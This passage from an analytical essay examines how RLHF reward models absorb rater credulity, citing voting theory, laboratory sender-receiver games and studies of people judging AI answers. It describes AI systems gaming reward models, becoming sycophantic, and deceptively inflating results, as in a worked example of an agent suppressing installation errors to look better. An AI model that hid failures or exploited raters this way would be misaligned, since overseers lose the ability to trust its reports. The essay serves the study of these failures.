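Y beats both X and W head to head, but X has the highest Borda count because everyone prefers X to W and the sceptical raters put Y last. The fitted scores place X about 0.3 points above Y, so the reward model predicts that 58% of raters would pick X over Y, when 40% do. The model ranks X and Y correctly in this case, but the ranking depends on this error about the raters.

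It does so only if W appears often enough. Halpern and colleagues' version of the theorem weights each opponent by its share of the pool from which the company draws pairs. Under that weighting, X ranks first if W makes up more than 20% of the pool, and Y ranks first otherwise. If the pool contains four versions of X, four of Y and one of W, Y ranks first. Adding two paraphrases of W puts X first, although no rater's preferences have changed. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* treats this sensitivity to near-duplicates as a defect of standard reward learning. It is also a practical concern because language models readily produce many rewordings of one answer.

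The pool of answers can also make the result worse. Suppose a company has better raters, 60% sceptical and 40% credulous, and it replaces W with V, a polished answer containing a glaring error. The sceptical raters rank X, Y, V, and the credulous ones rank Y, V, X. X now beats Y by 60 to 40, but Y has the higher Borda count, 70% to 60%, so the credulous minority decides the outcome. A policy that has already learned to please credulous raters will produce many answers like V.

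Some developers treat disagreement among raters as noise and train only on the majority's choice for each pair. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks answers by the number of head-to-head contests they win. In the case with W, Y wins both of its contests and comes first however common W is, so majority labels would remove the accident that put X ahead.

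Siththaranjan and colleagues show that hidden context is not always a problem. If the differences between raters add the same kind of independent noise to every answer, the reward model ranks answers by their average value to raters, which is usually what a company wants. Differences in level are unlikely to meet this condition, because a credulous rater's error depends on how exaggerated the answer is. When the condition fails, comparisons alone may not contain enough information to recover the average.

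Siththaranjan and colleagues also ran a test on real data, though the raters differed in their instructions rather than their level of reasoning. In a public dataset from Anthropic, some raters judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The researchers trained three reward models and tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52% of these prompts, compared with 4% for the model trained on harmlessness data and 25% for the model trained on both. The combined model kept most of the first model's ability to judge helpfulness but also much of its weakness, and its scores gave no sign that the data came from two groups of raters.

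Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the single fitted reward model as a "mythical" user and study how badly real users can fare. The worst case gets worse as people choose more consistently. A person who always picks the better answer reveals nothing about how much better it is, so a majority with a mild preference can outvote a minority with a strong one. With values between 0 and 1, a rationality parameter of 10 and one comparison per person, no method can guarantee more than about a fifth of the best achievable average value. RLHF's guarantee is far weaker, and for some ways of choosing pairs it has none. These results are based on people's own valuations. Credulous raters' valuations are mistaken, so a method that did well by this standard could still favour Y.

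The analysis above assumes that each answer's score can be set independently. A real reward model has to score answers nobody has rated, using features they share with rated ones, so what it learns about polish from one prompt affects its scores on others. Halpern and colleagues review a proof that, with such shared features, a reward model can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every rater agrees on the right one, because misranking that pair lets it fit the other comparisons better.

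### Raters who see only part of the work

AI systems increasingly do things that raters never see, such as running commands or reading web pages. Raters then have to guess what happened, and their guesses depend on what they believe about the system.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a rater who sees a partial record, forms a belief about what really took place, and chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula using the value they expect under that belief. Standard training assumes that the rater saw everything. It therefore learns how good the behaviour looks instead of how good it is. Lang and colleagues measure the difference with two quantities. The overestimation error is the amount by which an episode looks better than it is, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse. Either is zero when it does not apply. They then define two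 failures by comparison with the best possible policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher average overestimation error, and looks better to the rater.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower average underestimation error, but is worth less in truth. It spends effort on making its good work visible.

Neither definition requires the policy to intend anything. The main theorem applies when what happened fully determines what the rater sees. If the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best, then the policy that looks best shows at least one of the two failures.

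In one example, an AI agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software toolkit. The rater sees only a log. The agent can skip CUDA, try to install it normally, or try with error messages suppressed. If the log does not mention CUDA, the rater believes with probability $p$ that the agent hid a failure and with probability $1-p$ that it never tried to install CUDA.

Some hypothetical values show how the incentive arises. Say that a successful installation is worth 10, not trying is worth 0, a visible failure costs 5 and a hidden failure costs 6, and that attempts succeed half the time. A normal attempt is worth 2.5 on average and looks it. An attempt with errors hidden is really worth 2, but looks like

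$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (-6p) = 5 - 3p$$

Hiding errors looks twice as good as honesty to a fully credulous rater ($p = 0$). A rater who thinks silence means a hidden failure 80% of the time still values the concealed attempt at 2.6, and so still rewards it. Honesty looks better only when that probability is above 83%. Lang and colleagues simulated this example with their own values, and the trained agent switched from hiding errors to normal installation exactly at the threshold they had calculated.

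Too much suspicion causes the opposite failure. In a companion example, a software installation adds nothing to the log when it succeeds. If the rater doubts that a missing entry means success, the agent learns to print a long, detailed log that the rater does not want to read. A chatbot trained by very sceptical raters might fill its answers with citations and checks that nobody needs.

Lang and colleagues let their rater hold any belief rather than using a level-k model. They note that the gap between how good the policy's behavior looks and how good it is vanishes if the rater knows exactly which policy produced the record and reasons perfectly about it. A rater at a fixed level cannot meet this condition for long, because the rater's belief about how the policy behaves stays the same while training rewards the policy for departing from that belief wherever the departure looks good.

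### How wrong the model of raters can be

A company might respond by replacing the Bradley-Terry assumption with a better model of its raters. That model will also be somewhat wrong, so it matters whether a nearly right one is good enough.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study this question in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, but for people who demonstrate a task rather than compare answers. A learner watches what people do, assumes a model of how they choose, and infers what they value. They prove that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model can produce a huge error in the inferred values.

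In their illustration, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an unknown parameter determines whether high or low numbers are good. The learner assumes that the person tends to pick good numbers, with some noise. This is almost true, but when low numbers are good, the person greatly overvalues a tiny interval next to 1. The interval can be arbitrarily narrow, so the assumed model is right nearly everywhere, but the person still picks 1 and the learner wrongly concludes that high numbers are good.

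Hong and colleagues regard such cases as unlikely, because the person's error has to sit exactly on the choices that the learner happens to observe. They also prove a reassuring result. The condition is that the logarithm of the choice probability be strongly concave in the unknown values, meaning roughly that it has a single, well-rounded peak. Then

$$\text{expected squared error in the values} \;\le\; \frac{2}{c} \times \text{average error in the model of people}$$

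The constant $c$ measures how sharp the peak is, and the error in the model is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Improving the model of people then steadily lowers the upper bound on the error in the inferred goal. Simulations with several biases supported this, as did a test in which 10 people played a computer game about landing a spacecraft. The players generally failed to allow for gravity, and the error in the inferred goal fell as the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards the players' actual behavior.

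The same pattern appears when raters compare a single pair of answers, X and Y. If 5% of raters are credulous and the rest can see the quality, the fitted gap between X and Y is 1.74 instead of 2, a minor error. If 60% are credulous and 40% are sceptical, the fitted gap has the wrong sign. The reassuring result is of little use in that case, because the Bradley-Terry model is then badly wrong about raters.

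It is also doubtful that sceptical raters satisfy the condition. Hong and colleagues explain it intuitively by saying that, as the value of an option rises, a person who has started to like it less should not start to like it more again. The sceptical rater described earlier violates this by giving honest answers of quality 6, 7 and 8 estimates of 5.5, 4.5 and 5. The last estimate is 5 because the rater thinks that such a polished answer can only be an exaggerated 5. Credulous raters do not cause this problem, because their estimates rise with polish.

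*Human irrationality* (2021) used simulations to compare a learner that knew which irrationality a simulated person had with one that always assumed noisy but unbiased choice. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the irrationality itself, which makes the choice of model look more important. This fits Hong and colleagues' bound, since a model that ignores a strong bias has a large error. Lang and colleagues have a similar result for partial records. When the rater's choices contain enough information to determine the true values, a small mistake about the rater's beliefs leads to only a small mistake about the values. The case for modelling raters is therefore reasonably good if the model gets the direction of their main errors right.

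### How optimisation enlarges a small error

Hong and colleagues measured errors in the inferred values and warned that some environments greatly amplify small errors. Training a policy against a reward model creates such an environment, because it searches for answers with unusually high scores.

In the idealised theory, training multiplies the share of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its score:

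$$\pi_\eta(A) \;\propto\; \pi_0(A)\, e^{\eta\, r(A)}$$

Here $\pi_0(A)$ is the answer's share before training, and $\eta$ (eta) is the strength of optimisation, which rises as the penalty on drift weakens. Suppose the untrained policy gives X and Y equally often, and the reward model favours Y by the 0.19 points that came from the mixture of raters. The trained policy then gives Y 55% of the time at $\eta = 1$, 86% at $\eta = 10$ and 99% at $\eta = 25$, so strong optimisation turns a narrow majority among raters into near-certainty in the policy.

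Errors on rare answers can do even more harm, because they barely show up in an average. In this example, the starting shares come from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), and the qualities and scores are hypothetical. A policy gives a good answer (quality 6) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (quality 4) 49% of the time, and a glossy but wrong one (quality 1) 2% of the time. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the glossy answer an 8, so its average error is only 0.14 points.

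| Strength of optimisation | Good answers | Mediocre answers | Glossy, wrong answers | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 49% | 49% | 2% | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 68% | 25% | 7% | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 70% | 9% | 21% | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 31% | 1% | 69% | 7.4 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1% | 0% | 99% | 8.0 | 1.0 |

Quality improves at first, as good answers replace mediocre ones, and then collapses. The score rises throughout, so a company watching only the score would miss the collapse. By the last row, the policy gives the glossy answer about 50 times as often as before, and the average error has grown about 50-fold, to 6.9 points. According to *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), ratios of this kind govern how errors measured on the original data carry over to the optimised policy.

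The early improvement is not guaranteed. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) analyzes a small exact model with two faulty reward functions. One overvalues bad answers that are rare at first, and true reward climbs from 0.31 to about 0.67 before falling to 0.40. The other overvalues an answer that is already common, so true reward falls from the start. Credulous raters could produce either pattern, depending on how often the untrained policy gives answers that look better than they are.

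A reward model's accuracy matters most at the top of the scale. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) derives a formula in which errors among the highest-quality answers dominate the loss. If a reward model ranks the best 10% of answers correctly and misjudges all the others, training with moderate optimisation still comes close to the ideal result. A reward model that is accurate except at the top looks fine under light optimisation but fails as optimisation increases. Raters' credulity is likely to cause errors at the top, since answers made to impress raters get high scores. A reward model that predicts 70% of raters' choices correctly may still be wrong about these answers.

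Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace how one systematic rater error, a preference for answers that agree with the user's mistaken beliefs, affects the policy. They prove that under weak optimisation a behaviour becomes more common if answers that show it score higher, on average, than answers that do not. When the Bradley-Terry model fits the data, whether agreement becomes more common depends on the average log-odds that raters pick an agreeing answer over a correcting one. Raters can favour agreement in most pairs without making it more common, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many slight preferences for agreement. The same result holds for any behaviour, including polish beyond what the content deserves.

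Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on questions to which the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers. The reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on the others, so the average gap in score predicted the direction of the change. The experiment does not show why raters favoured agreement. Credulity is one possibility, but the researchers suggest that raters may find agreement supportive or share the user's mistake.

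More data does allow stronger optimisation if the errors are random. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the gain in true reward over the untrained policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality, $K$ is the permitted drift (again a KL divergence), $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The limit on drift should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which is slow. Even with $p = 1$, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 20%. Bradley-Terry noise leaves this rule intact and affects only a constant in the gain that a company can be sure of achieving. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons fitted the rule closely, but a large reward model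 stood in for the human raters, so the data contained no shared human mistakes. If raters do lean one way, a company that relaxes its limit as the dataset grows will be giving the policy more room to exploit an error that the extra data has not reduced.

Limits on drift can also fail outright. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) discusses a result called catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If extremely high scores are not rare enough, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score while barely drifting by the usual measure. It is unknown whether credulous raters produce scores distributed this way. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, in its model, a sufficiently capable system that maximises a faulty reward ends in catastrophe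 unless an astronomical amount of information went into specifying that reward. It also proves that some faulty rewards still improve outcomes when the system's capabilities are limited enough. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* argues that some reward errors are harmless or even helpful during training.

Companies can also partly fix the problem by collecting fresh comparisons of the trained policy's answers. Once every answer is equally polished, credulous raters will go by any other sign of quality they can see, so the new data can teach the policy to prefer good polished answers to bad polished ones. But credulous raters will still mark down a plain, correct answer when one appears.

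## Laboratory games: how far people reason about a sender

The 60/40 split between credulous and sceptical raters in the earlier example was hypothetical, and nobody seems to have measured the real split. Economists have measured something similar in laboratory games, where students play for money and decide how far to trust a sender who may gain by misleading them.

### Games without messages

Many estimates of how many steps people think through, including Camerer and colleagues' average of about 1.5, come from games in which nobody sends a message. Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford ran another well-known experiment of this kind in 2006, with 16 two-person guessing games. According to Hsieh and Wang's *Cheap Talk Games* (2016), it found that the level-k model accounts for most of the predictable part of people's departures from equilibrium.

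Wright and Leyton-Brown (2012), in *Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Behavioral Game Theory Models For Predicting Human Behavior*, tested the main models on choices held back from the fitting, because a flexible model can fit the noise in old data and then predict new data badly. They took 400 choices from each of nine published datasets, fitted each model to nine tenths of the data, and measured the probability it assigned to the remaining tenth. Stahl and Wilson's 1994 model, in which people reason at most two steps and choose noisily, predicted best. It beat models with only one of these two features. Wright and Leyton-Brown conclude that limited reasoning and noisy choice are separate phenomena, so a good model of raters would probably need both.

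Using the Poisson cognitive hierarchy model, they estimate with 99% confidence that the average number of steps is between 0.51 and 0.59, much lower than 1.5. An average of 0.55 would mean that 58% of players are at level 0, compared with 22% for an average of 1.5. The low estimate may be partly due to the model's assumption that higher-level players never make mistakes. Under that assumption, every odd choice is attributed to a level-0 player choosing at random, even if a higher-level player was just careless. A related paper, *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013), recommends a cognitive hierarchy model with noisy choice added.

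For raters, the bigger limitation is that these games have no sender to believe or doubt.

### Receivers who trust too much

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, ran the sender-receiver game from the theory section, mostly with undergraduates at UCLA. The sender saw a number, equally likely to be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and sent the receiver a message about it that could be false. The receiver then chose a whole number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned 110 points for matching the true number, and fewer the further off the choice was. The sender earned the most when the receiver's choice was too high by a set amount, between 0.5 and 4 depending on the round. Both players knew this amount and could see each other's possible payoffs.

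When the sender wants the receiver to choose a number 4 above the true one, the theory predicts that messages carry no information and that receivers ignore them and always choose 5. In the 580 rounds played under this condition in the main sessions, the correlation between the true number and the message was 0.39, and the correlation between the message and the receiver's choice was 0.54. The theory predicts zero for both. Cai and Wang call this overcommunication, meaning that senders reveal more of the truth and receivers rely more on messages than the theory predicts.

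Receivers took the sender's incentive into account. The correlation between message and choice was 0.97 when the sender wanted a choice 0.5 above the true number, and it fell steadily as that amount rose. But receivers discounted the messages too little. When the message was 9, the true number averaged a little under 6, and receivers chose 6.6 on average. When the message was 7, the true number averaged about 4, and receivers chose 4.8.

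This cost receivers money. In the longest session, a receiver would have earned about 58 points per round by believing every message, 72 by ignoring the messages, and 77 by making the best use of them. Receivers actually averaged 66, so they would have done better to ignore the messages, even though the messages contained useful information.

Cai and Wang concluded that trust in experts is not an important part of why receivers rely on messages more than the theory predicts. They ran a session with 48 people in which the senders themselves had unreliable information, and receivers still relied on the messages too much.

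They estimated levels from the longest session, in which 32 people played 31 rounds and each person was the sender in roughly half of them. Cai and Wang assigned a person to a type if at least 60% of the person's choices fitted it, within a margin of one. The results for receivers were:

- Three were credulous and chose the number in the message.
- Three discounted the message on the assumption that the sender had exaggerated by 4.
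- Eleven ignored the message and chose 5, which is both the level-2 choice and the equilibrium choice.
- Nine chose roughly what was best given how senders in the session actually behaved.
- Six fitted none of these types.

Only about one receiver in ten was fully credulous. The evidence for the second type, the simple sceptic, is even weaker, because all three receivers classified this way fitted a more sophisticated type equally well. Cai and Wang broke ties in favour of the lower level.

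Whether these types can explain the overall excess of trust depends on what is assumed about the people who fitted none of them. Cai and Wang matched the averages well when they assumed that these unclassified people were credulous half the time and chose at random the other half. When they assumed a mixture of the two lowest levels instead, the model predicted too much communication. They also fitted a quantal response equilibrium, which has noise but no levels, and it did fairly well. It predicted a correlation of 0.40 between message and choice, compared with 0.52 for the better version of the level model and 0.53 in the data from that session. The level model came closer, but it relied on an assumption about the unclassified people that nobody had tested independently.

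### What senders look at

Later experiments with this game classified only the senders. They provide less evidence about how many raters might be credulous, but better evidence that people reason in levels.

In *Pinocchio's Pupil* (Wang, Spezio and Camerer, 2009), the true number ran from 1 to 5, and the sender gained most when the receiver's choice was 0, 1 or 2 above it. The 60 subjects, students at Caltech, played 45 rounds and earned between $12 and $27 plus a show-up fee. The researchers tracked the eyes of 22 senders to see which payoffs they looked at before choosing a message.

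Senders' eye movements largely matched the levels estimated from their messages. Level-1 senders looked mostly at two of their own payoffs, one if the receiver chose the true number and the other if the receiver chose the number the sender wanted. Level-2 senders also looked at the payoff one step further along. Eye movements are useful evidence because different ways of thinking can lead to the same message. A similar study of raters could help distinguish those who think about the writer from those who don't. Wang and colleagues tracked only senders, and suggest studying receivers' eye movements too.

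The eye-tracking also showed that senders had trouble taking the receiver's point of view. They spent about five times as long looking at the payoffs for the true number as at those for any other number, although the receiver did not know which number was true. Their pupils widened more when they told bigger lies, which could be a sign of guilt or of mental effort. Guilt seems less likely, since senders who looked more at the receiver's payoffs told bigger lies on average.

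Hsieh and Wang repeated the experiment with 118 students at National Taiwan University, without eye-tracking. Each student played 20 rounds of the original game and then about 40 rounds of a simpler one with only three numbers. The students earned about $29 on average. Overcommunication appeared in both games.

| People classified | Honest or credulous (level 0) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Best reply to actual play, or equilibrium | No clear type |
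|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and Wang, receivers | 9% | 9% | 34% (includes equilibrium) | 28% | 19% |
| Cai and Wang, senders | 6% | 25% | 31% | 13% | 25% |
| Wang and colleagues, senders | 18% | 25% | 25% | 32% | – |
| Hsieh and Wang, senders, five numbers | 14% | 39% | 47% | Not separated | – |
| Hsieh and Wang, senders, three numbers | 12% | 25% | 63% | Not separated | – |

Hsieh and Wang did not sort receivers into levels, but they published the receivers' choices. In the three-number game, the message was "3" in 1,105 of the rounds where the sender wanted the receiver to choose 1 above the true number. Receivers believed it 18% of the time. This was a mistake, because the true number averaged about 2.1 in these rounds. The correct choice was 2, which receivers made 67% of the time. The 18% is higher than the share of fully credulous receivers in Cai and Wang's session, but it is a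 share of choices, not people, so some of it may be carelessness.

### Whether a person's level is stable

The evidence that a person's level is a fixed trait is mixed, even across two versions of the same game. Of Hsieh and Wang's 59 senders, 35 were at the same level in both games, 18 were at a higher level in the simpler game, and six were at a lower level in it. If levels were fixed, a company could give its raters a short game and then adjust for each rater's level.

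Hsieh and Wang think senders moved up because they expected their opponents to reason further in a simpler game. They consider this consistent with the level-k model but not with cognitive hierarchy models. That conclusion seems too strong, because the steps are also easier to work out with three numbers than with five. The simpler game also always came second, so practice may have contributed, although the researchers found little sign of learning within either game.

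Levels seem less stable across different kinds of games. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015) tested the same people on two families of games, and *Strategic Reasoning in Persuasion Games* (Li and Schipper, 2020) cites their paper as evidence that levels are not necessarily stable from one game to another.

A person's level can depend on whether they are sending or receiving. One of Cai and Wang's subjects usually sent the message 9 regardless of the true number, which is a level-2 strategy, but believed two thirds of the messages they received. The two most honest senders, by contrast, were also credulous receivers. A rater who knows how to make a weak answer look good may therefore fail to notice when an AI system has done the same.

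### What people make of silence

AI systems can also mislead raters by leaving things out. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) studied silence using a game that 324 people played for 45 rounds each, earning $26.60 on average. The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher guess.

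In theory, a sender with a 5 will report it, so silence means 4 or less. A sender with a 4 will then report it too, and so on down to 1, so receivers should guess 1 whenever the sender is silent. In practice, senders reported a 4 or a 5 more than 90% of the time, but a 2 less than half the time overall. Without feedback, receivers guessed about half a point too high on average when the sender was silent. With numbers from 1 to 10 instead, the average error was 0.8 points.

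Carelessness doesn't explain this. Jin and colleagues used rounds in which the sender had reported the number to estimate how often receivers guessed at random or were generous to the sender. When they applied the same rates to the silent rounds, the predicted guesses were lower than the actual ones. The model fit much better when it included naive receivers, who think silence is equally likely to hide any number. Most receivers were estimated to be either almost completely naive or hardly naive at all, which suggests two distinct groups rather than everyone being slightly naive.

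The estimates for the group as a whole are very imprecise. Among people who switched roles without feedback, receivers' beliefs were somewhere between 3% and 56% of the way from correct to fully naive. The experiment also can't show which theory of naivety is right, because a level-1 receiver and a fully cursed one draw the same conclusion from silence in this game.

Senders understood the situation better. In sessions where people kept the same role throughout, senders estimated that receivers would guess 2.27 after silence. The actual average guess was 2.24, so staying silent with a 2 was reasonable.

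Li and Schipper found more scepticism in a game where senders could be vague but could not stay silent. In their main version, a seller with a good of quality 1, 2, 3 or 4 had to name a set of qualities that included the true one. The buyer then chose how many units to buy. The seller earned $4 for every unit sold. A buyer who bought three units, for instance, earned $18 if the quality was 3 but only $4 if it was 1. The 372 participants, at the University of California, Davis, played 30 rounds and were paid for one of them, earning $17.48 on average including a show-up fee.

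A sceptical buyer assumes the product has the lowest quality included in the seller's message. When participants played the four-quality game throughout, the buyer assumed this and was right in 76% of rounds, compared with about 12% if everyone had chosen at random. Buyers made the choice that full reasoning predicts in 59% to 99% of cases, less often when the message was vaguer.

Li and Schipper describe these levels of reasoning as relatively high. Their method needs no assumption about level 0, because it repeatedly rules out choices that a cautious player would not make, but it may tend to overestimate how much people reason. A buyer needs seven steps of reasoning to respond correctly to the vaguest message, but someone who follows the rule "assume the worst" will make the same choice without any of them. A message such as "2, 3 or 4" also states the worst case, whereas a receiver who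 gets no message has to think of it. Raters might likewise be more suspicious of an answer that says its code passes "most" tests than of one that does not mention tests, though neither experiment tested this.

People also seem to make this mistake outside the laboratory. Film companies sometimes withhold a film from critics until it opens, a practice Brown, Camerer and Lovallo studied in *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012). According to Jin and colleagues' summary of that paper, companies tended to withhold weaker films, and the data suggest that customers did not fully infer that these films were worse. This makes it harder to dismiss the laboratory results as confusion about an artificial game. But some cinemagoers may not have noticed that there were no reviews, which is a different mistake from noticing and drawing too weak a conclusion. Raters could make either mistake about something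 missing from an answer.

### When feedback helps

Jin and colleagues found that feedback could almost eliminate the error. Two groups switched between roles in the same way, but people in only one of them learned the secret number and their own payoff after every round. In the last 15 rounds, when the sender stayed silent, receivers with feedback guessed 1.50 on average, and the secret number averaged 1.46. Receivers without feedback guessed 2.09 on average, and the secret number averaged 1.67.

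The receivers who improved seem to have learned which guesses paid without learning much about how senders behaved, so they may not have understood why silence was a bad sign. At the end, the researchers asked people to estimate how often senders had reported a 2. The feedback group's average estimate was 32%, but the true figure was 50%, and this error was at least as large as in the groups without feedback.

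After the 45 rounds, the researchers also showed some participants how often senders in their session had reported and withheld each number. This was enough to work out the right guess, but their guesses still did not improve over the next five rounds.

In Cai and Wang's longest session, receivers learned the true number after every round but did not become more sceptical. The correlation between message and choice was 0.50 in the first five rounds and 0.56 in the last six. Cai and Wang contrast this with a 2001 experiment by Blume, DeJong, Kim and Sprinkle, in which receivers became less gullible. Those receivers played 60 rounds, met the same opponents about ten times each, and saw a summary of what other pairs had done.

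Receivers may also learn more when feedback makes their mistakes clear. In Jin and colleagues' game, senders who stayed silent usually had a 1 or a 2, so receivers who guessed 3 or 4 were repeatedly wrong. Feedback was less clear in Cai and Wang's game, where receivers who believed a message of 9 were sometimes right.

People may also learn lessons that apply only narrowly. Half of Li and Schipper's participants played 15 rounds of an easier version with two qualities before the four-quality game. They saw their own payoffs after every round, but the practice did not make them better at the harder game. Raters move between medical questions, code and poems, so they would have to apply what they learn across tasks that differ much more than these two games.

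Raters seldom find out which answer was right, so the closest comparison is Jin and colleagues' no-feedback groups, in which much of the error remained after 45 rounds.

### From laboratory receivers to raters

The most important difference between the two settings is that receivers in the laboratory know what the sender wants, because they are given instructions and a table of payoffs. They used this information, relying less on messages when the sender had more to gain from exaggeration. Raters may know only that an AI system wrote the answers. If nobody tells them that training rewards the system for answers people like, they have less reason to discount polish. The laboratory figures may therefore underestimate how credulous raters are.

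Other differences could make raters less credulous than laboratory receivers. Raters can read the answer and sometimes check it, while receivers see only a number or a blank. Raters may also have seen chatbots make mistakes before starting the job. But almost all the laboratory evidence comes from students, often at selective universities, who may reason further than the average rater, or just differently. Li and Schipper found that participants who scored higher on an abstract reasoning test also reasoned at higher levels in the game, but the effect was small.

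Unlike some raters, laboratory receivers also earn more when they are accurate, but this difference may matter less than it seems. Jin and colleagues had 57 receivers make one more decision for ten times the usual payoff. Their choices fell short of the best possible expected payoff by 9.3%, not significantly different from 10.5% in the earlier rounds. Senders who faced the same increase did improve. One decision per person isn't much evidence, but the result fits the earlier argument that trying harder is not enough to make raters accurate when they have mistaken beliefs about the writer.

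Receivers in these games judge one message at a time, whereas raters compare two answers, and comparing cancels any error the answers share. Cai and Wang's receivers guessed too high for both message 7 and message 9, but their average guesses differed by 1.8, close to the difference of about 2 between the true averages.

The error remains when only one sender exaggerates. If an honest sender has a 7 and a liar has a 5 but claims a 9, the average receiver would prefer the liar. So would a receiver who made the best possible use of the messages, because nothing in them shows who is lying. A rater who makes the equivalent mistake about two AI answers is therefore not necessarily gullible.

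A rough calculation shows how much the missing knowledge of incentives might matter. Suppose 32 raters compare the earlier answers X and Y, where X is better but Y is more polished, and the raters divide into types in the same way as Cai and Wang's receivers. The three credulous raters and the three who discount both answers equally choose Y 73% of the time. The 11 who ignore polish choose it half the time. The nine sophisticated raters choose it 27% of the time if they reason like the sceptical rater described earlier, and the six unclassified ones choose it 62% of the time if they are half credulous and half random. Overall, the raters would choose Y 50% of the time, so the reward model would score X and Y equally.

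Suppose the receivers who ignored or discounted messages did so only because they had seen the payoff table, and would otherwise have believed the messages. The raters would then choose Y 71% of the time, and the reward model would score the worse answer about 0.9 points higher.

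## Studies of people judging AI answers

People who judge real AI answers also tend to err in one direction. The studies that measured these errors did not test level-k models, so credulity is only one possible explanation. Other possible explanations are carelessness, ignorance of the subject and a preference for polished writing, though some of the experiments rule out one or more of these.

### Confident wording and missed errors

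Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. A hidden instruction told the model to respond either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers marked the errors they found, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. These are the results for factual errors, leaving out answers in which the model refused to help:

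| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers found an error | Researchers found an error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

By the researchers' count, authoritative answers were about twice as likely as cautious ones to contain a factual error. Crowdworkers reported errors in them less than a third as often. The researchers' figures are rough, since each comes from about 60 answers, and the researchers concede that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. They also presumably took more care than the crowdworkers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of expertise.

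Still, the crowdworkers trusted authoritative answers more, as a credulous rater would. A fully cursed rater would ignore tone, and a rater who understood these models would trust such answers less. Carelessness alone would make raters miss errors whatever the tone, unless a confident tone made them less likely to check, which would itself be a kind of credulity.

Two other results from the same experiments fit less well. Crowdworkers reported about as many factual errors in simply worded answers as in answers full of technical terms, but the technical terms should have impressed anyone who took every sign of expertise at face value. Crowdworkers also marked answers as less factual when they belonged to a different question, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the question. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a general impression of an answer and let it affect their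 other judgements. A confident tone could improve that impression even if the rater had no belief about the writer.

A third possibility is habit. People who have learned to judge doctors and mechanics partly by their tone, a skill that UK AISI mentions, may judge a language model the same way, even though it can produce whichever tone it is asked for. The credulous rater's assumptions in a level-k model could plausibly come from this habit, so the habit and level-k explanations are compatible.

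In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had crowdworkers, experts and language models judge deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Scoring several aspects of each answer separately made the language models' evaluations more accurate, but did not significantly improve the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers probably missed many of the factual errors, because if they had noticed them and just cared more about style, a separate score for accuracy should have shown it.

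The effect does not seem to be limited to English or to difficult subjects. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends the work on confident wording to other languages. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), arguments by GPT-4o swayed people's ratings of how plausible answers to commonsense questions were. Ignorance is a weak explanation for this, because the questions require no expertise. The researchers chose GPT-4o because people in a preliminary study had found its arguments the most convincing. The result therefore shows that such arguments can sway people, but is only weak evidence of how often they do.

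### Agreement with the user

Raters may also favour answers that agree with whoever asked the question. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public comparison data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, friendly or authoritative. They estimated how much each feature affected which answer raters preferred. No single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, and in some versions of the analysis an authoritative tone mattered more than agreement.

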